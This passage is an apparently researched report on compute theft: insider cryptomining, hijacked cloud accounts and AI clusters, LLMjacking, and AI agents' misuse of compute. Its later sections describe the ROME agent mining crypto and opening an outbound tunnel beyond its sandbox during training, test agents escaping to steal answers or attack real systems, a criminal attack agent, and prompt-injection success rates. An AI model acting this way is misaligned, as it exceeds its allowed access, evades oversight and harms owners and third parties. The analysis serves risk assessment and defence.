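| Digital River | Up to six months | Over $45,000 | Over $7,000 | About 6.4 |
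| Sarov | Up to five months | $17,700 | Not published | – |
| Harvard | Not published | Not published | Not published | – |

The Digital River ratio rises to about 7.6 if MEXC's figure of $5,895 is used for the coins he mined. The two figures for his gain may differ because Ethereum's price changed before he sold. Outsiders can gain more relative to the computing they take. *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, reports that a man defrauded two cloud companies of more than $3.5 million in computing and mined nearly $1 million of cryptocurrency. The ratio in that case is about 3.5.

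These cost figures measure different things. Digital River's was a bill for rented machines. CSIRO's was an estimate of the capacity it lost for legitimate jobs, and included hardware and software. At Sarov the computers were otherwise unused, so the mining may have displaced no work. For a research cluster, the ratio therefore compares the thief's gain with the value of the computing, which may exceed the money the owner lost.

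The gain also depends on when someone values the coins. The NSF researcher mined about 78 bitcoins, which the inspector general valued at between $103 and $128 each. The government later auctioned the cryptocurrency and returned almost $820,000 to NSF, according to the NSF Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2018). That was more than five times the cost of the computing. The gain came from the rise in bitcoin's price and does not show that supercomputers mine efficiently.

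By 2014 supercomputers were extremely inefficient at mining bitcoin. For *US Government Bans Professor for Mining Bitcoin with A Supercomputer*, Alexander and Cohen (2014) asked Michael Taylor, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, about Sequoia, then one of the most powerful American machines. Taylor estimated that it could mine about $40 of bitcoin a day while drawing as much electricity as 4,000 homes. The article gives the cost of that electricity as about $24,655 a day, roughly 600 times the earnings. Specialised mining chips had caused the earnings to collapse. In about half a year, the combined capacity of all bitcoin miners had grown from 4,500 to 58,600 times Sequoia's. Anyone mining on general-purpose machines had reason to switch to other currencies, which probably helps to explain the lower ratios of cost to earnings at CSIRO and Digital River.

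Mining was profitable in these cases only because the victims covered the cost; the CSIRO contractor would otherwise have lost A$67,246. A thief who wants the computing itself avoids that loss by not converting it into coins. At the ratio in the CSIRO case, a miner who stole 10,000 GPU-hours that would cost $2 each to rent would turn $20,000 of computing into about $2,500. A thief with a model to train could use all 10,000 GPU-hours, or about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP on the chip described in the first section.

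Training needs a long run on connected chips, so that thief may still waste much of the computing. At CSIRO's ratio, though, using the computing directly is worth more than mining if the thief can make good use of more than about an eighth of it. At the NSF ratio, the break-even point is a fifteenth or less. A thief who uses the computing directly can also steal less for the same benefit. To gain $20,000, the miner in the example would have to take about $160,000 of computing, and an owner is more likely to notice a theft that large.

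### How far to trust a sample of people who were caught

All five cases became public because someone noticed the mining and someone disclosed it. Harvard banned one person, and outsiders know about the case because a student newspaper reported an internal email. Other universities may well have handled similar cases without publicity.

Some insiders have probably escaped notice. Copos and Peisert (2020) explain in *Catch Me If You Can*, a study of ways to identify programs from a machine's power use, that centres often struggle to find out what their users are running. Job logs commonly record only a program's name, which the user may have left as a meaningless default. Copos and Peisert write that the NSF incident was not the first of its kind and that more were likely.

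The known cases cannot show how many others there were. Five known cases would imply about ten in total if half of all such thefts became public, but 250 if one in fifty did. The NSF case offers a small clue, since two of the three institutions found the mining only after a warning. But it involved one user, and those two institutions might have noticed eventually.

The sample probably over-represents conspicuous theft. Harvard's miner was consuming significant resources, and CSIRO's was slowing down the machines. At the NSF centre and at Sarov, a connection to the outside exposed the mining. A bill or a usage report was not the first sign in any case with a published explanation. Someone who took 1 per cent of a cluster might not have caused a slowdown or a complaint, so the typical insider theft could be much smaller than these cases.

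The ratio of the victim's cost to the miner's gain is more trustworthy than any estimate of how common such thefts are. It depends mainly on the hardware, the currency mined and how the victim prices computing, and much less on whether anyone notices the theft. However, the cost figure often comes from the victim, who has little reason to choose a low one.

None of the five cases involved a cluster built for AI, and the most recent mining ended in May 2021, so they are a poor guide to what staff might do with AI clusters now. Someone who works on an AI cluster may have a direct use for stolen GPU-hours, such as training a model for a private project. That job would look far more like the cluster's ordinary work than a mining program looks like climate research.

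## Theft of cloud accounts and AI clusters

A thief with access to a cloud account can rent new machines in the owner's name within minutes, up to the account's quota, whereas the insiders at CSIRO and Sarov could take only a share of existing machines. The former employee who mined on Digital River's AWS account ran up more than $45,000 in charges in up to six months, or about $250 a day, and other thieves have taken far more.

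The loss from a stolen account can far exceed the owner's normal spending. For example, a company might usually run 100 virtual processors at four cents an hour each, which costs $96 a day, but have a quota of 2,000. A thief who fills the quota raises the bill to $1,920 a day. If the company has the same quota in each of five regions, the bill could reach $9,600 a day, 100 times the usual amount.

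### Mining in other people's accounts

In February 2018 RedLock, which sold security monitoring to cloud customers, reported that intruders had mined cryptocurrency in an AWS account belonging to the carmaker Tesla. The intruders had found credentials for the account in an administrative console that Tesla had left open to the internet without a password. RedLock came across the console while searching for unprotected ones. Tesla said that it fixed the problem within hours of hearing about it and had found no effect on customers' privacy or the safety of its cars. Neither company published how long the mining lasted, how many machines it used or what it cost, so the case is a poor guide to the scale of such thefts.

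Of 50 recently compromised machines on Google's cloud, 43 (86 per cent) were mining cryptocurrency, according to The Block's *Hacked cloud accounts are being used to mine crypto, says Google* (2021). Google's figure is a rough measure of how common mining was in 2021. In 58 per cent of cases the mining software arrived within 22 seconds of the break-in, and Google concluded that scripts were installing it without human involvement, according to ITPro's *Hacked Google Cloud Platform instances are riddled with cryptominers* (2021). Google's own summary, *Illicit coin mining, ransomware, APTs target cloud users* by Mechler and Rosenblatt (2021), mentions only that this "sometimes" happened within 22 seconds.

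Even if Google had drawn its fifty machines at random, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere from about 74 to 93 per cent. A bigger problem is that the sample could include only break-ins that someone had discovered. Mining keeps processors busy around the clock, so it is easier to notice than an intruder who copies a few files and leaves, and the 86 per cent figure probably overstates how often intruders mine. The figure also counts machines, not processor time, so it doesn't measure how much computing the thieves took.

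Most of these intruders did not need much skill. Mechler and Rosenblatt attribute many successful attacks to poor security habits, and the causes have changed little since. Based on its threat report for the first half of 2026, Google Cloud still lists flaws in customers' software, weak or stolen credentials and incorrect settings among the ways most attackers get in.

By late 2025 some thieves were using up the full quotas of the accounts they broke into. AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign* describes attacks on multiple customers that began on 2 November 2025. The attacker logged in with stolen credentials that had close to administrator rights, checked each account's quotas and had miners running within ten minutes. AWS describes 14 groups of machines, each set to start with 20 and allowed to grow to 999, for a total of 280 at first and a theoretical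 maximum of 13,986. An ordinary account's quota would stop them long before that. Once the groups could grow no further, the attacker started more machines directly to use up the remaining quota.

Some of the groups requested the kind of GPU machines that companies rent for AI. The attacker used them to mine cryptocurrency, but anyone with the same credentials could have used them for other work.

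AWS sells GuardDuty, the monitoring service that detected the campaign, and the article recommends buying more of it. The article's timings are still good evidence, because AWS can directly see what happens in its customers' accounts. But the article does not give the number of victims, the computing hours stolen or the cost. The package containing the mining program was downloaded more than 100,000 times, but victims can't be counted from downloads, because one attack could involve dozens of groups of machines that each downloaded the package.

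Every step of the campaign depended on valid credentials, not on a fault in AWS's own systems. A hijacked agent that manages cloud machines would already have such credentials.

### Two multimillion-dollar schemes

Charles Parks of Omaha, Nebraska, mined cryptocurrency with more than $3.5 million of computing from two cloud companies and did not pay for it. From January to August 2021, he opened numerous accounts of his own under various personal and company names, rather than breaking into other people's. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York, he told one provider that he was building an online training company that would teach 10,000 students at once, but neither the company nor the students existed.

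The providers questioned his data usage and growing unpaid balances, but he put them off. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York alleged in *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (2024) that they also gave him higher levels of service and let him defer his bills. A low starting quota limits a new customer only until someone at the provider believes their reasons for wanting more. The theft averaged about $14,400 a day over eight months.

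Parks pleaded guilty to wire fraud in December 2024. The following August a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison and ordered him to forfeit $500,000 and a Mercedes-Benz. The court had not yet decided how much he must repay. Because he had opened the accounts himself, the two providers bore the loss and no other customer was billed.

Police in Ukraine arrested a 29-year-old man in Mykolaiv on 9 January 2024 on suspicion of mining cryptocurrency in other people's cloud accounts. Europol (2024) announced the arrest three days later and said that a cloud provider had given it information about compromised customers a year before the arrest. Investigators believed that the man had mined more than $2 million of cryptocurrency. SecurityWeek reported that Ukrainian authorities alleged the operation began in 2021, took over more than 1,500 accounts through automated password guessing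 and created more than a million virtual computers.

The thief gained an average of roughly $1,300 in coins per account and $2 per virtual computer. A machine that earned only $2 was probably small or short-lived, so the count of a million machines overstates the scale of the theft. Europol said that the account holders were left with "huge cloud bills" but did not give a total. If the victims lost 3.5 times what the thief gained, as in the Parks case, their bills came to about $7 million. At CSIRO's ratio of 8.1, the total would be about $16 million. Both estimates rely on ratios from other thefts and could be far off.

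### ShadowRay and the AI clusters left open

In the ShadowRay campaigns, attackers took over clusters that companies had already set up for AI work. Ray is free software that divides AI tasks among many machines. From September 2023 to March 2024, attackers exploited a weakness in it to target organisations in education, cryptocurrency, biopharma and other sectors, according to *ShadowRay*, an entry in the cyberattack catalogue of MITRE, an American non-profit. Oligo Security, which discovered the campaign and sells software that detects attacks on running programs, described it as the first known attack on AI workloads through weaknesses in AI infrastructure. *Lessons Learned from the “ShadowRay” Campaign*, from the R Street Institute, an American policy institute, repeats the claim but adds "reportedly".

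Ray's developers dispute that it has a flaw. They built Ray to run the jobs it receives, and they say users should keep it inside a tightly controlled network. Many users have connected it to the open internet anyway. The developers published advice and a tool for checking a cluster's settings, but no corrected version.

Oligo found a new campaign by different attackers in early November 2025. It may have been running since September 2024. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes one hijacked cluster of more than a thousand machines that would cost over $3 million a year to rent. Miners were using all the processor capacity on about 60 per cent of it. At that price, the whole cluster costs about $8,200 a day, and the part the miners were using about $4,900. Lumelsky and Elbaz do not say how long the mining lasted, so the yearly price does not show how much the stolen computing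 was worth.

The price of three million dollars a year works out to about $340 an hour, or roughly 34 cents for each of a thousand machines. Lumelsky and Elbaz put the rental price of an A100, a GPU that companies widely use for AI, at $3 to $4 an hour, so most of the machines were probably modest ones without such chips. The same money would rent 85 to 115 A100s around the clock, which would be far more useful for training a model.

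The attackers looked for GPUs, particularly A100s. On one cluster, the Ray dashboard showed the GPUs as idle while nearly 24 gigabytes of GPU memory were in use. A company whose cluster was hijacked this way might not get an unusual bill, because it was already renting the machines, but its own work would run more slowly or stop. Lumelsky and Elbaz saw rival groups of thieves shut down each other's miners and sometimes the owner's jobs.

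Attackers could sometimes reach things more valuable than computing time. One server gave access to 240 gigabytes of compressed source code, AI models and data. Lumelsky and Elbaz also found passwords for a company's production database. An AI developer might lose more if someone stole a finished model than from months of mining.

The number of victims is uncertain. Lumelsky and Elbaz used Shodan, a search engine for connected devices, to count more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet. Some of these are decoys that security researchers set up to attract attackers, and Lumelsky and Elbaz confirm only "a portion" as vulnerable or compromised. They also describe the earlier campaign inconsistently, writing in one passage that it had compromised thousands of servers and in another that only thousands were exposed at the time. Both could be true only if attackers had reached a very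 large share of the exposed servers. Oligo began looking at Ray again because its own customers used it, and the article ends with a demonstration of its product. The account of the hijacked clusters is nonetheless detailed and persuasive.

Lumelsky and Elbaz think a language model wrote some of the attackers' scripts, because the scripts contained explanatory comments of the kind models add. A model would have helped the attackers write code faster, but the comments do not show that an AI agent chose the targets or ran the campaign.

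Losing their accounts on code-sharing sites did little to stop the attackers. GitLab removed their account on 5 November. They had moved to its rival GitHub by 10 November, and when GitHub blocked them a week later, they opened another account within two hours.

### LLMjacking

In LLMjacking, the thief takes a language model's output and does not need to control a processor. If the thief uses a stolen key, the provider runs the model on its own processors and charges the key's owner for every token, a piece of text about the size of a short word. The model runs on the victim's processors if the thief instead uses a model server that the victim has left exposed.

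The best-known estimate of the cost comes from Sysdig, a company that sells cloud security and that introduced the term in May 2024. Sysdig had found attackers using stolen cloud credentials to reach hosted models, and worked out what they could have cost a victim on Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for renting access to models. It took a quota of 500,000 tokens a minute, an average price of $0.016 per thousand tokens for Claude 2, and four regions:

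500 × $0.016 × 60 minutes × 24 hours × 4 regions = $46,080 a day

Later in 2024 Sysdig raised its estimate to more than $100,000 a day, because newer models cost more per token. Both figures assume that a thief uses the entire quota every minute of the day, and neither comes from a customer's actual bill. Using that much would take a large pool of users or an automated system, so a thief who sells access could come closer to it than someone with a single chatbot.

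LLMjacking costs the victim a great deal for the amount of computing involved. Sysdig's worst case comes to 2.88 billion tokens a day. A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter (one of the adjustable numbers that make up the model) for each token. For a model with 100 billion parameters, a size chosen here only for illustration, the day's work is:

2 × 10¹¹ × 2.88 × 10⁹ ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP

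The chip described in the first section would need about 400 hours for this. At $2 per GPU-hour, $46,080 would rent 23,040 hours. Answering queries uses chips much less efficiently than training does, so the real number would be higher than 400, perhaps several times higher. Even so, a dollar of stolen model access probably represents much less computing than a dollar of stolen machine rental, partly because the provider's price also has to cover the cost of developing the model and any profit.

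A thief with a stolen key can resell the model's output, use it to write software, or collect it to train another model. The thief can also run up an enormous bill without any new machines appearing in the victim's account.

### The gateway to Amazon Bedrock

Some companies send all their requests to AI models through one server, called a gateway, which holds the access keys and logs who requested what. An intruder who takes over the gateway could steal both processor time and model access.

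On 12 June 2026 the British security company Darktrace detected cryptocurrency mining on a customer's gateway, a rented AWS machine that had permission to use Bedrock. The machine ran LiteLLM, free software that passes requests to different companies' models. Darktrace warned the customer, and the machine was soon offline, according to SiliconANGLE's *Darktrace finds AI gateway with Amazon Bedrock access hijacked for cryptomining* (2026). Darktrace had no logs from the machine, so it inferred the mining from a download that appeared to contain a common mining program and, minutes later, repeated connections to a mining pool, a service through which miners combine their computing power and share the rewards. It could not establish how the intruder got in.

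The next day, another of the same customer's accounts sent requests to list and use Bedrock's models from an internet address in Vietnam. The requests failed. The account had previously connected mostly from Amazon's own addresses. Darktrace lacked the evidence to link this to the mining, and its findings do not show that anyone obtained model output through the gateway. The intruder who succeeded mined Monero on the processor of a machine that had access to some of the most expensive AI services available.

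That may mean only that the mining was automatic and nobody looked at what else the machine could do. Sean Malone, the head of security at BeyondTrust, which sells software for controlling access rights, told SiliconANGLE that this kind of intrusion had been familiar since at least 2018, but that intruders could now find more credentials and permissions in one place. KBI.Media's *When AI infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface*, which reprints Darktrace's account, makes a similar point.

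Other attackers have deliberately targeted gateways. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* describes a 90-day study by Wiz, a cloud security company, which set up decoy servers and recorded what attackers did to them. Some mined cryptocurrency, and others tried to extract credentials from running AI systems. Decoys are good evidence of what attackers want, but not of losses, because no real company depends on them. Darktrace's case involved a real company, but only one, and Darktrace published no figure for the cost.

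### Bitcoin miners sent to another pool

In November 2026 thieves broke into Luxor Commander, software for managing large numbers of bitcoin-mining machines, and switched customers' machines to a different mining pool. The machines kept working normally, but their rewards went to someone else. The cryptocurrency news site CoinDesk traced 0.243 bitcoin in payments to an address associated with the attack, according to Radar Digital's trade-site article *Attack on Luxor diverts Bitcoin mining rewards*. Luxor promised to compensate the affected customers.

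The amount was tiny by industry standards. The world's bitcoin miners together earn about 450 new bitcoins a day, so they earn 0.243 bitcoin in about 47 seconds. However, the figure is secondhand and covers only one address. The thieves may have used others, in which case the real total is higher.

These machines contain chips that can do almost nothing except mine bitcoin, so nobody could have used them to train or run an AI model. The theft is still relevant because processor activity and electricity use would have looked normal throughout, and an owner could have discovered the loss only by comparing the work the machines did with the money received. The chemist whose hijacked agent adds a mining program to real jobs would have a similar problem.

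### Who pays, and what a day of theft costs

The account owner usually bears the loss. AWS places the actions in its 2025 case on the customer's side of its "shared responsibility model", under which AWS secures the cloud and customers secure what they do with it. Europol also said that account holders bore the cost in Ukraine. Providers can waive fraudulent bills, but neither AWS nor Europol says how often they do.

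The published costs measure such different things that they need converting to a common rate before anyone can compare them.

| Case | Cost per day | What the figure measures | Who bore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital River | About $250 | Bill for rented machines, averaged over up to six months | The customer |
| Parks | About $14,400 | Unpaid services, averaged over eight months | The two providers |
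| One ShadowRay cluster | About $4,900 | Rental price of the part in use by miners | Not public |
| LLMjacking | $46,080 | Sysdig's calculated maximum in four regions | The customer, unless the provider waives the bill |

Only the Digital River and Parks figures come from completed thefts, and both went through a criminal court. The largest number in the table is also the most hypothetical. For a stolen account with an ordinary quota, a few hundred to a few thousand dollars a day is a more realistic starting estimate than Sysdig's maximum. The account of a company that trains AI models may have a far larger quota, and losses of tens of thousands of dollars a day are quite possible there, since a thousand GPUs at $2 an hour each cost $48,000 a day.

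The real loss to Parks's providers may have been well under $3.5 million if their machines would otherwise have stood idle, like the unused computers at Sarov. When the customer pays for the stolen hours, the provider earns money from them and has a weaker financial reason to prevent the theft. Even so, AWS alerted its customers in 2025, and a provider brought the Ukrainian case to Europol.

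## What AI agents have done with other people's compute

No hijacked agent is publicly known to have diverted a large amount of computing time. In the known cases of processor misuse, the agents either misbehaved on their own or were run by attackers. One agent mined cryptocurrency on its developers' GPUs while they were training it, and criminals have written instructions for another to break into strangers' machines and install miners. Researchers have measured how often planted instructions take over an agent in tests, but few real hijackings have been reported, and most of those involved stolen passwords and keys.

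### ROME, the agent that mined during training

The best-known errant agent is ROME, an open-source coding agent that an Alibaba-affiliated team describes in *Let It Flow* (2025). The team was training ROME by reinforcement learning, in which an agent attempts a task, a program scores the result, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. ROME attempted its tasks in sandboxes, environments meant to be sealed off from other computers. The team's software can run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once, too many for anyone to watch.

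Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from servers being used to train an AI agent. Some alerts concerned attempts to reach the company's internal network, and others concerned traffic that looked like cryptomining. The team first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as a misconfigured network or an outside break-in, but the violations recurred irregularly across several training runs. Staff then compared the firewall's timestamps with their training logs and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. They also saw in the logs that the agent had started the steps that led to the traffic.

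The team reports that ROME diverted GPUs assigned to its training to cryptocurrency mining. In one instance, it also opened a connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address, which could have given someone there remote access. Neither action was requested in the agent's tasks or needed to complete them.

Afterwards the team searched its logs for similar behaviour, wrote new training tasks with security traps, and trained the model on examples of safe responses. It also tightened the restrictions on the model, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026).

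The team's account of the incident gives no date, number of GPUs, duration or cost. It mentions a statistical analysis of the logs but reports only the categories of misbehaviour, without counts. The description is consistent with eight GPUs mining for twelve hours (96 GPU-hours, worth $192 at $2 per GPU-hour) or a thousand GPUs mining for a week (168,000 GPU-hours, worth $336,000).

It also omits where the coins went. Mining software needs an address to pay, which would help show who was responsible. If the address belonged to a known criminal group, ROME had probably run someone else's malicious program. An address copied from a public tutorial would suggest that the agent had set up the mining itself.

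An outsider may have been behind ROME's mining. The team built ROME's training tasks partly from more than 20,000 public code repositories and from developer forums. If one of those sources contained a hidden mining program or planted instructions, the logs would still have shown the agent starting the code that led to the mining. The team states that no prompt asked for mining, but an agent also reads files, error messages and documentation, and the team does not explain how it ruled those out. Its conclusion that the behaviour arose during training deserves some weight because it had the full logs, but nobody outside the team can check it.

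It is also unexplained how the traffic reached the company firewall, since the team's sandbox software is supposed to control each sandbox's outgoing network traffic. The team calls the mining an "instrumental" side effect of training, a term for behaviour that helps an agent towards some other goal. But coins would not have raised ROME's score on a programming task, so it is unclear what goal the mining would have served.

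Later accounts have added detail but no evidence. *Alibaba's AI Agent Hijacked GPUs and Dug Reverse SSH Tunnels*, by the security vendor Grith, claims that ROME got into billing accounts to approve more expensive computing and had worked out that extra resources would help it complete its training. Neither claim appears in the team's account. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* says the behaviour was not seen in training, although the alerts came from the training servers. The entry in the OECD's international database of AI incidents, *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026), has an AI-generated summary, and the reason it gives for listing the case refers to an unrelated lawsuit about a chatbot. The only evidence for ROME's mining is therefore the team's first-hand account, though the team had little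 to gain by inventing an embarrassing incident.

Other agents have broken out of tests, but no mining was reported in those cases. IBM's *AI hacking tests exposed enterprise security problem* reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an internal security test and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to steal the test's answers. At Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), agents under test attacked real systems and left credentials for one another in a shared online repository. NSFOCUS's *AISI Reveals AI Agents Autonomously Attacking Real People and Systems* reports that the institute then reviewed all 122 test samples, which contained more than 212,000 messages. A similar review of ROME's logs, with the counts published, would show how many episodes of mining there were.

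### An agent built to break in and mine

In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec captured the instructions for an agent that criminals had designed to carry out entire cyberattacks. Symantec used a honeypot, a decoy that posed as an AI service left open to the internet. The agent's instructions were to find targets, break into them, steal credentials and install cryptocurrency miners, according to *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026). The agent had about 74 tools and could take up to 100,000 steps without human approval.

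The agent would have stolen compute from two sets of victims. Its operators meant to use LLMjacking to get the language model that planned its steps, and the mining would have run on the machines it broke into. If each step used 10,000 tokens, a full run of 100,000 steps would cost the model's owner about $16,000 at the price Sysdig assumed in its first LLMjacking estimate.

The captured instructions are good evidence of intent. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the operators sent their entire working prompt to the decoy and expected a live model to act on it. They were trying to use the agent, so we can infer more from the prompt than from a design found in a forum post. But the decoy did not run any of the tools, so Symantec learned what the agent was supposed to do but not whether it could do it. A commercial model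 might have refused the work, and a weaker open model might have lost track of the task long before step 100,000.

A day later, the decoy received another request from a different address. It contained a script to install Monero-mining software, apparently written for servers that manage security cameras. The decoy recorded the script without running it. Security camera servers are unlikely to have many powerful processors, so a thief would need a great many of them to match the computing power of one AI cluster.

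Symantec's honeypot also logged more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Markovic describes most of them as searches for model servers, attempts to use stolen keys and probes for exposed settings. The total measures how many people or programs are looking for free access to AI models, not how many attacks this agent made. Neither account of Symantec's work gives a number of victims, hours of mining or coins earned.

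### Thousands of credentials in six hours

A case that Google published in September 2026 is better evidence of what attacker-run agents have achieved, although the agents were after credentials rather than compute. Investigators from Mandiant, Google's incident response business, traced the attack to someone who appeared to be after money. The attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then used an AI coding chatbot and written instructions to set up a group of agents there. The agents collected thousands of third parties' credentials in less than six hours, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026).

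The agents handled technical problems without an operator. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) explains that their traffic looked legitimate because it came from the victim's own internet addresses. The agents therefore used the victim's cloud account as a base for attacks on other people. This fits the definition of compute theft, but scanning for credentials needs little processing power, and the published accounts do not include how much the agents used.

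The credentials could be worth far more than that. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reports that Google found a separate server, run by an automated system called Recon, that was organising and checking more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for cloud and AI services. It is unknown how many of them would have let a thief start machines. If one in a hundred did, and each account lost $250 a day, as Digital River did, the combined loss would be nearly $60,000 a day. Sorting stolen keys by what they open is tedious for a person, so agents that do it could make it worthwhile to exploit accounts that thieves once ignored.

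These attacks still depended on a person to break into the first organisation and write the agents' instructions. This is why Google Threat Intelligence Group's *From Prompting to Autonomy* (2026) could describe the six-hour case while Google maintained that it had not seen fully autonomous attacks on real targets. That statement may already be out of date. *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold* (2026), which the same group published on 16 November, opens by observing that attackers increasingly deploy autonomous multi-agent systems.

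The clearest thefts of GPU time in Google's September findings may not have involved an agent. In April an attacker used an exposed GitHub access token to start high-performance GPU machines at the victim's expense. National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* adds that the attacker set up AI services in the victim's account and then looked for more GPUs. Google also suspects a China-linked group of running openly available AI models inside other organisations' cloud accounts, where commercial model providers cannot monitor its prompts. Neither report mentions mining. Some thieves already seem to want GPUs for AI work, as one would expect from the comparison between mining and direct use in the insider cases.

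### How often planted instructions succeed

The evidence on hijacked agents comes mostly from tests. The most detailed figures are from the public hijacking contest that CAISI summarised. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2 per cent) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

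An attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out a specific harmful action. In most scenarios, the agent's final answer also had to give the user no sign of this. A program checked the action, and a language model graded the answer. The actions ranged from marking an important email as read to adding a hidden weakness to a company's code.

This definition is probably too strict for compute theft, because a thief does not always need the agent to hide the harmful action. If an agent starts a mining job on Friday evening and mentions it in the middle of a long summary, the job may still run until Monday. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 16 per cent of attempts led to the harmful action, and in roughly half of those the agent's answer also hid it. With more resistant models, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, the harmful action followed 1 to 3 per cent of attempts.

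Attacks on coding agents, which most resemble the agents researchers use on clusters, succeeded 2.5 per cent of the time, compared with 4.8 per cent for agents that used other tools, such as shopping or home automation services. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios may have looked more like the material developers use in safety training. If so, that training might protect agents less on a cluster with unusual software and local conventions.

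The contest made hijacking easier in some ways than it would be in practice. Participants could see the agent's conversation up to that point and knew which action they had to cause. They also got immediate feedback and competed for $40,000 in prizes. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper bound for attacks confined to a single turn of conversation. They did not test longer attacks, in which someone adapts to the agent's responses. The researchers include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models were in the contest, as well as staff of the American and British government institutes.

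OpenAI reported similar rates for a later set of models in August 2026. Instructions hidden in outside content succeeded on average 3.77 per cent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32 per cent against Terra and 2.94 per cent against Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded against Sol about 0.05 per cent of the time, roughly 75 times less often. An agent on a cluster mostly faces hidden instructions, because strangers can't type into its chat but can publish software and documentation that it will read.

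The two tests used different attacks, so their similar results do not mean that models stopped improving between them. CAISI showed in January 2025 how much the choice of attack matters, using an agent built on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. The best existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time, while the best new attack that CAISI and its British counterpart developed for that model succeeded 81 per cent of the time. An attack counted as successful if the agent completed the planted task, whether or not the user would have noticed.

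Newer models resist hijacking better than those figures suggest. Schneier (2026) reports progress at Anthropic in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. In June 2026 Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, discussed a public challenge in which all 6,000 attempts to hijack one assistant had failed. He still advised against using such systems where a hijacking could do irreversible damage, because a more skilled attacker might get through. The statistics support his caution, since zero successes in 6,000 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about one in 2,000, even for attackers no more skilled than the participants.

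CAISI found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were easier to hijack than leading American ones, including in tests where the planted instructions were to run malware. A cluster operator who lets users run any agent therefore accepts the risk of the most easily hijacked model they choose.

### Why a rate per attempt is not a rate per year

An operator cannot predict the number of hijackings in a year from these figures alone, because it also depends on how many planted instructions an agent encounters, which the tests do not measure. Suppose an agent reads 1,000 outside files a day, or 365,000 a year. It would encounter an attack that could work on it about once every three years if one file in a million contained one, and about 36 times a year if one in 10,000 did.

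If attempts are independent and each has the same chance of success, p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to three of the contest's rates.

| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt a year | 25 attempts a year | 250 attempts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 0.5% | 12% | 71% |
| 2.5% (coding agents, all models) | 2.5% | 47% | Over 99% |
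| 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 8.5% | 89% | Over 99% |

Switching from the most vulnerable model to the most resistant one reduces the risk considerably, but an agent that faces 250 attacks a year is still more likely than not to fall for at least one. Having an agent read fewer untrusted files could help as much as changing the model. A coding agent that falls for attacks at the average rate has a lower risk at 25 attempts a year than Claude Opus 4.5 has at 250.

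Real attempts are not independent, however, so the formula can be far off. In one experiment, CAISI staff gave an agent five different planted tasks, and 57 per cent of single attempts succeeded on average. When they tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80 per cent, whereas the formula gives almost 100 per cent. The gap arises because some tasks succeed nearly every time and others almost never, so repeating the latter adds little. One of the tasks that often succeeded was downloading and running a malicious program, which is also how a thief might install a miner.

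Attackers can succeed more often than the formula implies by reusing attacks that have already worked. In the contest, the 0.5 per cent rate for Claude Opus 4.5 mostly reflects how hard it was to find a successful attack. But when Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks against the same model, at least half worked again for the Claude and GPT families. They also took 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 and tried them on other models, where they worked at rates between 44 and 81 per cent.

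A thief could therefore test attacks privately on a rented copy of a model and publish only one that works. If 200 research groups then installed the same poisoned package, the contest's success rate of 0.5 per cent would imply one hijacked agent, and a rate of 50 per cent about 100. The real number would probably fall between the two, because each group's agent would be doing different work under different instructions.

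The amount of compute a thief gains by hijacking an agent depends on what the agent controls. An agent that can only edit files on a laptop has almost no compute to divert, while one that manages a company's training cluster may control thousands of GPUs. Hijacking the cluster's agent once could therefore yield more compute than hundreds of successful hijackings elsewhere.

### Developers' agents turned against their owners

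In the real hijackings reported so far, attackers have mostly used developers' agents to look for secrets. In 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group described malware called QUIETVAULT, which stole developers' access tokens and then used AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to search for other secrets. QUIETVAULT is a borderline case of hijacking, because the malware was already on the machine when it instructed the AI tool. The search was a short task, so it would have used little of the victim's paid model access.

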